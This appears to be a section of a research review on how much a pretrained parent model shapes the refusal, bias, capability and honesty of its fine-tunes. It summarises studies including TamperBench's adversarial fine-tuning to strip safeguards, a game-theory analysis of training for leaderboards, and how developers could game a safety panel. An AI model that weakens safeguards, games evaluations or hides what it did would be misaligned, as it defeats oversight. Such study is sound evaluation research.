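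Nearly all of the drop in correlation between fine-tunes comes with the change of parent. Changing the data mix as well makes only a small further difference, although the mix accounts for about half the variance in how often models fail. Both can be true because a data mix that makes a model fail a little more often on every prompt raises its average failure rate without changing the correlation. In all 25 data mixes, models with a shared parent were the most alike, followed by models that shared only the data mix, then models that shared neither.

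The correlation for unrelated models is high because some prompts are easy for every model to refuse and others work on nearly all of them. On a set of 1,212 prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak methods, Chang and colleagues removed this shared part by subtracting the average strength of each method and the average difficulty of each request. The gap in correlation between models with a shared parent and models with only a shared data mix then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Fine-tunes of the same parent therefore share weaknesses that the general strength of a jailbreak can't explain.

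These weaknesses are specific to one pretraining run, and repeating the run doesn't reproduce them. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with the original seed, data and code, but tiny differences in how graphics processors add numbers made the runs diverge at the first training step. Fine-tunes of the reruns and of the original had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for fine-tunes of models pretrained with different seeds and 0.985 for fine-tunes of the same parent on the same data mix. In breeding terms, a rerun is more like a full sibling of the first model than a clone. Fine-tuning is much easier to repeat. When they repeated the post-training of twelve models with the same seeds, the two versions of each model had a correlation of 0.9999.

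A small change late in pretraining can affect how a model's fine-tunes behave. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro that compared branches of a single pretraining run. The branches differed only in the last 1% of their text, but they refused differently after identical post-training. A raw model updated with a little extra pretraining therefore counts as a new parent in a progeny test.

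A fine-tune's pattern of failures is distinctive enough to identify its parent. For each of the 75 parents, Chang and colleagues took the fine-tune made with the second seed and found the most similar pattern among the 75 made with the first seed. This identified the right parent every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 prompts. They identified the data mix less reliably, in 24 of 50 cases. The method could become a way to check a model's ancestry when its weights are unavailable, but they have shown that it works only for models with the same fine-tuning recipe, and nearly all the fine-tunes in a public collection have different recipes.

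### Why 81% is not a general constant

All 150 models went through the same fine-tuning recipe, whereas recipes differ in most real families. Two parts of a fine-tune's score, the recipe effect and the interaction between parent and recipe, therefore could not vary, and the 81% is the parent's share of the remaining variation.

Suppose the variance is 20 between parents and 4 between seeds, as here, and add the invented variances from the earlier examples, 40 for interaction and 60 for recipes. The parent's share falls from over 80% to 20/64, or 31%, on a panel, where the recipe effects cancel. It falls to 20/124, or 16%, among downloaded fine-tunes, where they remain. With one recipe, a single fine-tune per parent gives a reliability of about 0.8, but only for predicting that recipe's results. With the added interaction, a single fine-tune gives 0.31, and reaching 0.8 takes nine fine-tunes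 per parent, each with a different recipe.

Chang and colleagues also tried a second set of safety data on the three parents from their main data mix. The gap between models with a shared parent and models with only a shared data mix was 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the original safety data, so shared weaknesses are not specific to one safety dataset. But this check doesn't test the 81% figure, which is about how often prompts succeed rather than which ones do.

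The 75 parents were also more alike than the models an evaluator would normally compare. They have the same size and design, and their data mixes come from five groups of English web text and similar sources. Meta's and Alibaba's models differ in size, design, languages and much else, which should increase the variance between parents. A general figure could therefore be higher or lower than 81%, depending on whether parents or recipes vary more.

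Another limit is that the models have only one billion weights, while many widely used open-weight models have from eight to several hundred times as many. The gap in correlation was somewhat larger in models with 150 million and 300 million weights (0.204 and 0.211) than in those with one billion (0.171). Three sizes on one data mix are not enough to establish a trend, but if the gap kept shrinking, the pretraining run would matter less in large models. Checking would take a lot of computing. Post-training one of the billion-weight models took about 30 GPU-hours, and repeating the pretraining took about 745. Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 GPU-hours, on an older processor, for each pretraining run of a model with seven billion weights.

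WildGuard overcounted failures to refuse. Two of the researchers labeled a sample of replies from the 150 models by hand and classified 29.7% as failures to refuse, while WildGuard classified 54.9% of the same replies that way. It caught nearly all the real failures, but almost half of the replies it flagged were refusals. Correcting for this cut the average score from 52.8% to 27.8% but barely changed the variance shares, which had been 51%, 31% and 18%.

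That correction assumes WildGuard is equally error-prone on every data mix, and the sample of about 16 replies per mix was too small to test this. The share of WildGuard's reported failures that were real ranged from 1% to 89% across the mixes, but chance alone could produce a range that wide. If WildGuard mislabels refusals from models trained on some kinds of text because of their style, part of the 49% credited to the data mix is WildGuard's error.

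Judge error could also inflate the correlations, because two fine-tunes of one parent often write nearly the same reply, and WildGuard would then make the same mistake twice. To check, the two researchers labeled 1,200 replies from four models. Pairs with a shared parent had a higher correlation than pairs with only a shared data mix, by 0.156 using the researchers' labels (interval 0.036 to 0.294) and 0.203 using WildGuard's. One of the researchers had registered the prediction in advance, and when the two resolved disagreements, the final label matched that person's about twice as often as the other's. However, each person's own labels also gave a positive difference, so the effect is probably real, though perhaps smaller than WildGuard's estimate.

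The parent's share probably also depends on the trait. Chang and colleagues describe earlier work on BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers fine-tune to classify text. In that work, changing the pretraining seed altered the models' answers less than changing the fine-tuning seed did, but it still shifted measures of social bias.

### Swapping instruction data between two parents

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) varied both the parent and the fine-tuning data in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two raw models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B from Google, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. With three seeds for each combination, this gave twelve models. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, and Google had fine-tuned T5 on Flan, so the paper calls swapping the datasets cross-tuning. The experiment is a small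 version of the crossed design that a panel needs.

They scored each model on 32 cognitive biases, which are errors of judgment first described in people. One is anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects an estimate. To measure it, they asked a model what percentage of a budget it would allocate to some purpose, then asked again after mentioning a figure of 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two sets of answers, scaled from −1 to 1, and it is positive when the model errs the way people usually do. They then measured the distance between the models' lists of 32 scores.

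| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The models clustered more by parent than by instruction data. Grouping by parent was statistically significant, but grouping by instruction data was significant only in a more detailed comparison that used 200 scores for most biases instead of one. In that comparison, a standard clustering algorithm that was not given the models' labels separated the OLMo models from the T5 models with two exceptions.

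Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. It is the larger of the two sources they compared, but most of the variation comes from neither. One of their clustering measures implies that the parent accounts for roughly 20% of the squared differences among the models and the instruction data for about 13%, with the rest coming from seeds, measurement noise and interaction. A random split into two groups would account for about 9%. The parent's share is much smaller than the 81% for refusal, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the refusal figure describes a single average and this one describes a pattern of 32 scores.

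The bias scores are noisy even when averaged over three seeds. When Itzhak and colleagues trained each parent on its original instruction data, the averaged scores had a correlation of only 0.49 with those of the developer's own fine-tuned OLMo and 0.59 with those of Google's fine-tuned T5. Unlike the developers, they trained adapters instead of all the weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Differences in settings and seeds were enough to change much of the pattern, even with the same parent and the same kind of data.

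The effect of the instruction data may also depend on the parent. On a chart of the models' scores, the OLMo models separated somewhat by instruction data, but the T5 models did not. If that pattern is real, an experiment with only one parent would have given a misleading picture of how much instruction data matters.

Belief bias shows why it can help to test a raw model's descendants. It is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether its logic holds. On the half of the belief bias test that uses valid arguments, the raw models scored close to zero, with OLMo at 0.04 and T5 at −0.03. After their developers instruction-trained them, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores on this test and a second one, and most of the T5 models had positive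 scores. The difference seems to come from the parents, though it hardly shows until someone fine-tunes them.

The two parents differ in size, design and pretraining data, so "pretraining" here means everything about the parent. Two parents are too few to tell which of these differences matters. Itzhak and colleagues also examined fine-tunes that other people had made from the seven-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, using either the Tulu-2 or ShareGPT dataset. Again the models clustered more by parent than by instruction data.

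### Bias before and after fine-tuning

An earlier paper, *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022), examined the related question of whether social bias carries over from a pretrained model to classifiers made from it. For example, a model that associates surgeons with men might produce a classifier that discriminates against women. The paper calls this the bias transfer hypothesis. Steed, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, for two separate tasks: identifying people's occupations from online biographies and recognizing toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

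In one study, researchers changed a model's biases in several ways before fine-tuning it. They added random noise to some of its weights, applied a bias-removal method at different strengths, and in one version skipped pretraining altogether. These changes had little effect on the biases of the fine-tuned classifiers. At every strength of bias removal, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon from a biography with "he" as from one with "she". Even a model with no pretraining had much the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93, although its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%. The Wikipedia task was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.64. Changing the pretrained model for that task reduced the typical bias a little but not the largest ones.

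In a regression analysis, differences between fine-tunes were associated more with the fine-tuning data than with the pretrained model's bias. In the biography task, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% improvement in how well the classifier recognized women relative to men. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with an improvement of only 0.5%.

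This looks like the opposite of the cross-tuning result, but the experiments differ in two ways. Each example in the biography dataset paired a text with the right answer for the task in which Steed and colleagues measured bias, so fine-tuning trained the model directly on the behavior being tested. The instruction datasets in the cross-tuning experiment were general collections of tasks and conversations, and little in them bears directly on anchoring or belief bias. The RoBERTa experiment also compared damaged or edited copies of a single parent, so it could not show how much real parents differ.

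Even so, the parent had some influence. Steed and colleagues balanced the fine-tuning data so that each occupation had equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies, but the pretrained model's biases hardly changed. This balancing sometimes had an effect, but only on models that had not been pretrained.

Other work on bias transfer has produced mixed results. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that fine-tuning a model to reduce bias still helped after the model was fine-tuned again, without further bias mitigation, for tasks such as hate speech detection and predicting occupations. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases in pretrained models tend to survive fine-tuning, even when the new data don't contain them. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) also found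 that fine-tuned models can inherit bias, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct it, often with little loss of performance.

Together, these studies suggest that a parent's traits persist when the fine-tuning data are unrelated to them and change when the data address them directly. If so, the parent would account for a larger share of the variation in refusal among recipes that use harmless business data than among recipes whose data conflict with safety training. This is a prediction, because most of the evidence comes from classifiers, which choose labels and do not refuse requests. Calculating the parent's share separately for each group of recipes in a panel would test it.

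### Model lines from one developer

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 instruction-trained open-weight models and concluded that refusal behavior is more consistent within model families than across them. By "family" they mean one developer's successive releases, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, not the fine-tunes of a single parent. Their result is still relevant to whether an evaluator can predict the behavior of a developer's next model from its last one.

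They measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. Their statistical test compared three generations of Llama with three of Qwen on ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups:

| | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 | 6.6%, 17.1%, 8.6% |
| Qwen 1.5, 2 and 2.5 | 3.2%, 2.7%, 3.3% |

Qwen's rate was steady, but Llama's more than doubled and then halved. The difference between the two developers was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), and neither was the difference in compliance with harmful prompts (*p* = 0.14). Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the lack of significance to the small number of generations. By the variance method described earlier, the developer accounts for about 61% of the variance in the table's six figures, but with only two developers the true share could be almost anything.

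They suggest that post-training shapes safety behavior more than a model's design or size does. Their audit can't separate these influences, because a developer usually keeps some of its pretraining data, design and post-training methods from one release to the next. Two of the models allow a cleaner comparison because they share a parent, Alibaba's raw Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek fine-tuned it to make its own 32-billion-weight model, and Alibaba made an instruction-trained version. On the harmful prompts in OR-Bench, another of the audit's tests, the DeepSeek model complied with 15.7% and Alibaba's with none. Since the parent is the same, this difference comes from the post-training, which in DeepSeek's case aimed to teach the model to reason through problems step by step.

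The audit also shows that the parent's share may depend on which failure the evaluator counts. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges, whose results had a correlation of 0.990 across models and tests for refusals of harmless prompts, but only 0.356 for compliance with harmful ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge put harmful compliance on ToxiGen at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. When two judges differ by a factor of ten on a single model, a small difference between two parents' fine-tunes on that measure may be uninformative.

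### Honesty

None of these experiments measured honesty, so their figures can't be used to estimate how much of the difference in honesty between fine-tunes comes from the parent. Refusal is a poor guide because developers train for it directly, with thousands of examples of requests to decline. Instruction data may contain little that affects whether a model keeps its answer when a user would prefer a different one. If a parent's traits persist where the fine-tuning data don't address them, the parent could account for more of the variance in honesty than in refusal. But this is a guess, and the data may affect honesty more than they seem to. For example, customer service transcripts in which the agent always agrees with the customer could teach a model to give way, even if every statement in them is true.

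The closest evidence is the cross-tuning experiment, whose anchoring test has the same form as the honesty score described earlier but differs in two ways. The anchoring test asks how to divide a budget, which has no correct answer, so a model that changes its answer has not necessarily stated something it had treated as false. Also, nobody in the anchoring prompt wants a particular answer, whereas the tour company in the honesty example wants its date confirmed.

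The design would carry over with few changes, since an evaluator could give the same pairs of questions to every fine-tune on a panel of raw parents. A simple program could compare short factual answers, such as years, which would avoid the judge errors that complicate the refusal results. The evaluator should plan for noisy scores, though. Itzhak and colleagues found that bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a factual knowledge test, and that for some biases one seed scored near zero and another much higher.

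Broader kinds of deception, such as concealing what the model did during a task, need separate tests. A parent's fine-tunes might stick to their answers about dates but still misreport their own work. Finding out whether the two behaviors are correlated would require measuring both in the same families.

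## Whether a parent's own score predicts its fine-tunes

Testing a parent directly takes one set of prompts, but a panel of the size proposed earlier requires training 72 models first. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how closely the parent's own score correlates with its parent effect, and the earlier examples only assumed values for that correlation. A large experiment on capability and two smaller ones on refusal give some idea of its actual value.

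### Capability before and after fine-tuning

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 open-weight models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning on each benchmark's training questions. The second test used questions the models had not seen. They worried that some models do well on a benchmark only because their developers happened to train them on similar questions. Fine-tuning every model on the same questions should remove that advantage.

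The models had between 70 million and 14 billion weights and came from six families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi. Some were raw and others instruction-trained. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests of language understanding, common sense, science, mathematics or medicine. For each pairing of model and benchmark, Zhang and colleagues trained an adapter for five epochs at each of three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. With 61 models and 24 benchmarks, that produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. Every model went through every recipe, as in a panel, but each recipe had its own test.

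They measured the agreement between two benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Sixty-one models make 1,830 pairs. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks with a tau of 0.52 order 24% of the pairs differently, and two with a tau of 0.76 order 12% differently.

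| | Models as released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau between two benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average tau between Natural Questions Open and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance that one factor explains, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variance that one factor explains, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Fine-tuning therefore halved the disagreement between benchmarks, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. The last two rows come from principal component analysis, which finds the single rating per model that explains the most variation across all the benchmark scores. After fine-tuning, this rating explains 86% of the variation and tends to rise with the amount of compute used in pretraining.

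These results compare one benchmark with another, but an evaluator deciding whether to run a progeny test needs to compare the models' ranking before fine-tuning with their ranking afterward. One of the study's charts allows an estimate of that comparison. It lists all 61 models, apparently in order of their scores on Natural Questions Open, a set of factual questions that models answer in their own words.

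| Model | Rank as released | Rank after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 1 |
| Yi-9B | 7 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 | 40 |
| Qwen2-7B | 40 | 10 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 50 | 14 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, instruction-trained | 60 | 29 |
| Pythia-70M | 61 | 61 |

Before fine-tuning, the instruction-trained Qwen1.5-7B ranked below the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million weights). It had probably learned many of the answers but did not give them in the short form the test expects, which fine-tuning would quickly teach it. Across all 61 models, the rankings before and after fine-tuning have a correlation of about 0.63. If a parent's own score predicted its parent effect only that well, its reliability would be about 0.4, and three fine-tunes would predict the effect better when *k* is 4.

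This is probably close to the worst case. Natural Questions Open agreed poorly with the other benchmarks when the models were tested as released, so the order of the models should change less on most other benchmarks. The chart also shifts models slightly up or down when their scores are too close to separate statistically, which adds a little error to the estimate.

### What the capability result leaves open

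The largest model had 200 times as many weights as the smallest. Across that range, almost any sound test will rank the models roughly by size, and a single factor will explain most of the variation. Choosing between three models of about eight billion weights is harder, and the 86% figure is weak evidence of how consistently fine-tuning would rank those. It also gives no direct evidence about models above 14 billion weights, which Zhang and colleagues left out because of the cost.

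They also dropped six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. That is reasonable for a study of rankings, but a progeny test should keep such failures.

The study's main limitation for safety is that every recipe trained the model on the same task that the test measured. The results show how well a parent learns a skill, which is what a company with a specialized task wants to know, but not what happens to the skills and habits that the recipe leaves out. In this respect the study is closer to a progeny test of refusal in raw parents than in instruction-trained parents. It also doesn't measure refusal or honesty.

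In a 2025 preprint of the same paper, Zhang and colleagues recommended fine-tuning before testing as a default part of benchmarking. In the 2026 version, they call it a complement to testing models as released, which is still the better guide for people who will use a model without changing it. They also found that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, works as a predictor for raw models and takes less compute.

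### Developers who train for the test

Unequal preparation may be an accident, but a developer can also deliberately train a model on a benchmark to climb its leaderboard. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) analyze this as a game in *Leaderboard Incentives*. The benchmark's designer moves first and decides how much fine-tuning every submitted model will get before the test. The developers then simultaneously choose how much extra training on the benchmark to give their own models. Extra training costs money, and the reward depends only on a model's rank.

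Chen and colleagues assume three things about scores:

- With equal training, a better model scores higher.
- Extra training helps less and less, until the score levels off.
- The extra training that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. Chen and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium of this game the leaderboard ranks the models correctly, because if a weaker model were ahead, the stronger one could retake the place for less than the weaker one had paid to get there. They also prove that nobody does any extra training in equilibrium. The developer of the weakest model can't overtake anyone, so it doesn't pay for extra training. The next developer then doesn't have to defend its place, so it doesn't pay either, and the same reasoning applies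 up to the top.

However, the equilibrium exists only if every developer finds that overtaking the model just above would take more effort than the higher rank is worth. If one developer can overtake its rival with little effort, it will, the rival will respond, and the rankings will never settle. Chen and colleagues argue that current benchmarks are unstable in this way, especially where many models have nearly the same score.

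If every model is fine-tuned before the test, a developer needs more extra training to overtake a better model, because the easiest gains have already been made. Chen and colleagues estimated how much more with Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, treating a larger model as a better one. They used WinoGrande, a test of working out which noun a pronoun refers to. With no fine-tuning beforehand, 18 training steps of eight examples each were enough to change the order of two models. After the designer had given every model 3,000 steps, it would take another 384,668 steps, or about three million examples. They calculated this from curves fitted to the training results, so the exact number means little, but the amount of training needed clearly rises steeply. Above a certain amount of initial fine-tuning, extra training is no longer worthwhile for any developer. That amount depends on how much developers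 value a higher rank, which is hard to measure.

Whether the competition settles also depends on how developers are rewarded. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English-French models, describes a similar game in which a developer's benefit grows with its lead over the average developer rather than with its rank. That game does have an equilibrium. Under some conditions nobody trains on benchmark data, and under others every developer trains on the same amount, which would raise all the scores without changing the ranking.

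### Would this work for a safety panel?

The same incentives would probably apply to raw parents, but only to some extent, because every recipe on such a panel includes the same safety examples. A developer who put similar examples into the pretraining data would lose much of that advantage once the other models trained on them too.

The proof does not carry over to instruction-trained parents. Training on a benchmark's questions pushes every model toward its highest possible score, which makes further gains harder. A harmless fine-tuning recipe usually lowers refusal instead, so the models do not approach a ceiling, and a little extra preparation by a developer could still change the ranking.

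A developer who knows the panel's recipes could also run them in-house and add safety training until the model's refusals survive those datasets. If the refusals also survived fine-tuning on other datasets, the model would have improved and the panel would have given the developer a good incentive. Otherwise, the panel would overrate the model. To check, an evaluator can publish some recipes, keep others secret, and compare a parent's scores on the two groups. Both groups should come from the same description of future users, because otherwise a gap in scores could come from a difference in difficulty rather than the developer's preparation.

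A company choosing a parent might require only that its fine-tunes refuse at least 80% of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues point out that when only the top few places earn a reward, the incentive to train for the test is concentrated near the cutoff. A minimum refusal rate would probably have the same effect on developers just below it. Their easiest way to pass would be to make the model refuse more of everything, which would show up only in the number of harmless questions it refused.

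### Six branches of one model

Two parents with the same refusal rate can lose very different amounts of it in further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the experiment that Chang and colleagues cited on the last stretch of pretraining, started from one copy of OLMo-2-1B, a model with one billion weights. Its developer had saved this copy early in pretraining, after about 49 billion tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. Lu and colleagues made six branches from it and continued pretraining each one on 500 million tokens from a single source:

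- ordinary web text;
- web text filtered in a different way;
- writing about how AI systems should behave;
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies and critiques or revisions of them;
- mathematical web text;
- synthetic educational text.

They then gave all six branches the same instruction training, which included examples of refusal. Afterward, the branches scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and capability, so an evaluator would have treated them as interchangeable parents.

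Every branch then received the same further training on 60,000 pairs of better and worse replies from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model scored the replies. This training targets helpfulness, not refusal. Lu and colleagues repeated both the instruction training and the further training with three seeds, then measured refusal on three sets of harmful requests, after removing any requests that also appeared in the safety text. They also put a copy with no extra pretraining through the same steps.

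| Last stretch of pretraining | Refusal rate after instruction training | Points lost in further training | Refusal rate left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 37.8 | 49.8% |
| Web text | 89.5% | 32.2 | 57.3% |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 | 64.2% |

The web branch refused slightly more than the safety branch before the further training and 6.9 points less after it, so ranking the parents by their own scores gave the wrong order for their fine-tunes. The gap was largest on XSTest, where the web branch lost 51.9 points and the safety branch lost 35.7. On AdvBench, they lost 11.7 and 8.4 points, respectively.

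None of the other four branches protected refusal consistently. The mathematical and refiltered web branches did not help. The writing about AI behavior helped a little on two tests and hurt on the third, although it contained more refusal phrases than the safety text. The synthetic educational text came closest, with a refusal rate after the further training that was not significantly different from the safety branch's, but it gave little protection on AdvBench. Three seeds are too few to rank the middle branches reliably.

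The order of the training text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained one branch on filtered web text followed by safety text, and another on the same two texts in reverse. Averaged over the three tests, refusal fell by 20.9 points in the branch that ended with safety text and by 35.9 points in the branch that began with it. Most of the safety text's protection disappeared when 500 million tokens of web text came after it.

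They also varied the further training, which makes the experiment a very small panel of two parents and four recipes:

| Further training | Web branch lost | Safety branch lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reply pairs scored by an AI model | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Reply pairs judged by human votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Rewards for finding greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Rewards for solving arithmetic puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |

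The safety branch lost 2.3 to 10.8 points less than the other branch with every recipe. In the two experiments with rewards for correct answers, both branches learned the task equally well, so the safety branch didn't keep its refusals by learning less. The parent's advantage seems to hold across quite different kinds of training, though both parents are copies of one model with a single change.

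The result also appeared in a second model, Pythia-1B, with the same web and safety texts added at about 50 billion tokens. The web branch's refusal rate started at 84.3% and fell 25.3 points after fine-tuning, while the safety branch's started at 79.6% and fell 10.5 points. An evaluator who chose by the parents' own scores would have picked the web branch, which scored almost 5 points higher, but its fine-tunes had a refusal rate about 10 points lower than the safety branch's.

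### When the last stretch is a tiny share

In the main experiment, the last stretch of training was 500 million tokens, about 1% as long as the pretraining before it. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with later OLMo checkpoints, for which 500 million tokens was a smaller share.

| Earlier pretraining | Last stretch as a share of it | Refusal saved by safety text, compared with web text |
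|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The first figure differs from the 8.2 points in the main result because these averages include the requests that overlapped with the safety text. The middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so its true value could easily be zero. Shrinking the last stretch at the early copy gave a similar result, with a clear effect at 50 million tokens and almost none at 5 million.

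Adding 500 million tokens of safety text to a finished model trained on trillions of tokens made no measurable difference. If the share of safety text is what matters, a developer would need about 40 billion tokens to reach the same 1% on a model like the 4-trillion-token OLMo. That may be more good safety text than exists, since Lu and colleagues had only 219 million unique tokens and repeated them to fill the last stretch of training. Adding so little safety text would not help a developer prepare a large model for a safety panel, but the experiment doesn't rule out other differences late in pretraining.

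The protection had drawbacks, because the safety branch also refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous and scored about 0.9 points lower on four capability tests. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' replies were. An evaluator who counted only refusals would therefore overstate how much safer the safety branch was.

The models were also very weak. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the safety branch got 25.2% after the further training, about what guessing would give. Stronger models may not lose refusals in the same way. The experiment shows that parents with nearly equal scores can have different parent effects, but it can't show how well scores predict fine-tunes when parents' scores differ widely, because it didn't include such parents.

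### Five parents and four harmless recipes

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) compared parents that did differ widely. To test an add-on that restores lost safety, they fine-tuned each of five instruction-trained models on each of four harmless tasks, using 9,000 examples per task. The tasks were sorting news stories by topic, judging whether film reviews were positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions.

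They tested every model on three sets of harmful requests and used another model, Beaver-dam-7B, to judge whether each reply was harmful. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a harmful reply, averaged across the three sets, so lower numbers are better.

| Parent | Parent's own score | News | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Yes-or-no questions | Average of the four fine-tunes |
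|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1 | 20.2 | 27.4 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6 | 41.2 | 53.3 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 43.1 | 49.2 | 36.2 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7 | 38.3 | 43.7 | 44.8 | 34.1 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 60.0 | 50.6 | 47.4 | 45.9 | 51.0 |

GLM-4-9B was the safest model before fine-tuning, and its fine-tunes were the safest under every recipe. Qwen2.5-1.5B was the least safe before fine-tuning, and its fine-tunes were the least safe on average. The order between them changed, and Llama-3-8B moved from fourth place to second. Its fine-tunes were only 3.5 points worse than it was, while those of the three Qwen models were 10 to 13 points worse than their parents. Two of GLM-4-9B's fine-tunes and one of Llama-3-8B's were safer than their parents.

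The change in the middle is partly noise. The variance within families, estimated by the method described earlier, is about 25, so the difference between two parents' averages has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-7B finished within 2.7 points of each other, so the table doesn't establish their order. But Qwen3-1.7B did lose its lead over Llama-3-8B, which was 8.1 points before fine-tuning.

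The parents' own scores correlate at about 0.85 with the averages of their fine-tunes, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.73. On the same figures, one fine-tune per parent would have a reliability of about 0.79, so the score after a single harmless recipe would be about as good a guide as the parent's own score. Both estimates are very rough because there are only five parents. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.99, and without GLM-4-9B the correlation falls to 0.67.

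The answer also depends on which harmful requests the evaluator uses. On AdvBench alone, GLM-4-9B was third before fine-tuning and first afterward, while Llama-3-8B stayed fourth.

The choice of judge matters even more. Wang, Kou and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3.5-Flash, judge a sample of replies from Qwen2.5-7B and its fine-tunes. It classified about 2% of the replies as harmful before fine-tuning and 3% afterward. Beaver-dam-7B had classified 32% and 43% as harmful on the full tests. Fine-tuning made the model less safe according to both judges. But if the other parents' rates were also only a few percent under Qwen3.5-Flash's stricter definition of harm, they would differ little, and the 200 requests sampled from each set would be too few to rank the five parents.

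## Adversarial fine-tuning and the worst descendants

The harmless recipes in the previous section weakened refusals by accident, but a malicious user does it on purpose, and can train many versions of a parent and keep the worst. The expected worst of *n* fine-tunes is therefore a better guide than the family's average to what this user ends up with, and *n* now depends on how many attempts the user can make.

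Even that figure is too optimistic, because it describes fine-tunes drawn at random. A malicious user chooses training data to weaken refusals and learns from each attempt. A harmfulness score should therefore be reported with the number of attempts, the computing time, the data and the user's skill, because it depends on all of them.

Developers need this information before they publish a model because, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses, they can't recall the weights afterward. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises them to consider a distribution of possible downstream variants instead of a single model, which is also the premise of a progeny test. The framework treats capability tests after adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open release, because ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound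 on the worst case.

### TamperBench

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same set of attacks. Sixteen were ordinary Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, half of them base models and half instruction-trained. The other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that researchers had modified to resist tampering.

They tampered with each model in nine ways. Two imitated a developer who fine-tunes on harmless text and accidentally damages the safeguards. Six trained the model on harmful examples, and the ninth left the weights alone and interfered with the model's internal processing of a prompt. For each of the first eight attacks, they ran 40 trials per model, using a search program that chose each trial's settings based on earlier results. This produced 320 fine-tunes per parent and 6,720 in all. They used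 one fixed setup for the ninth attack because each run took seven or eight times as much compute.

Another language model scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. From each set of 40 trials, Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful version that lost no more than 10% of the original model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

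Without this cap, the search can choose a broken model. Qwen3-8B answered 59% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before tampering, while the most harmful version produced by one attack answered 18% correctly, and guessing would give about 10%. Such a model may comply with every request and still be of little use to an attacker, so treating it as the worst descendant would overstate the danger.

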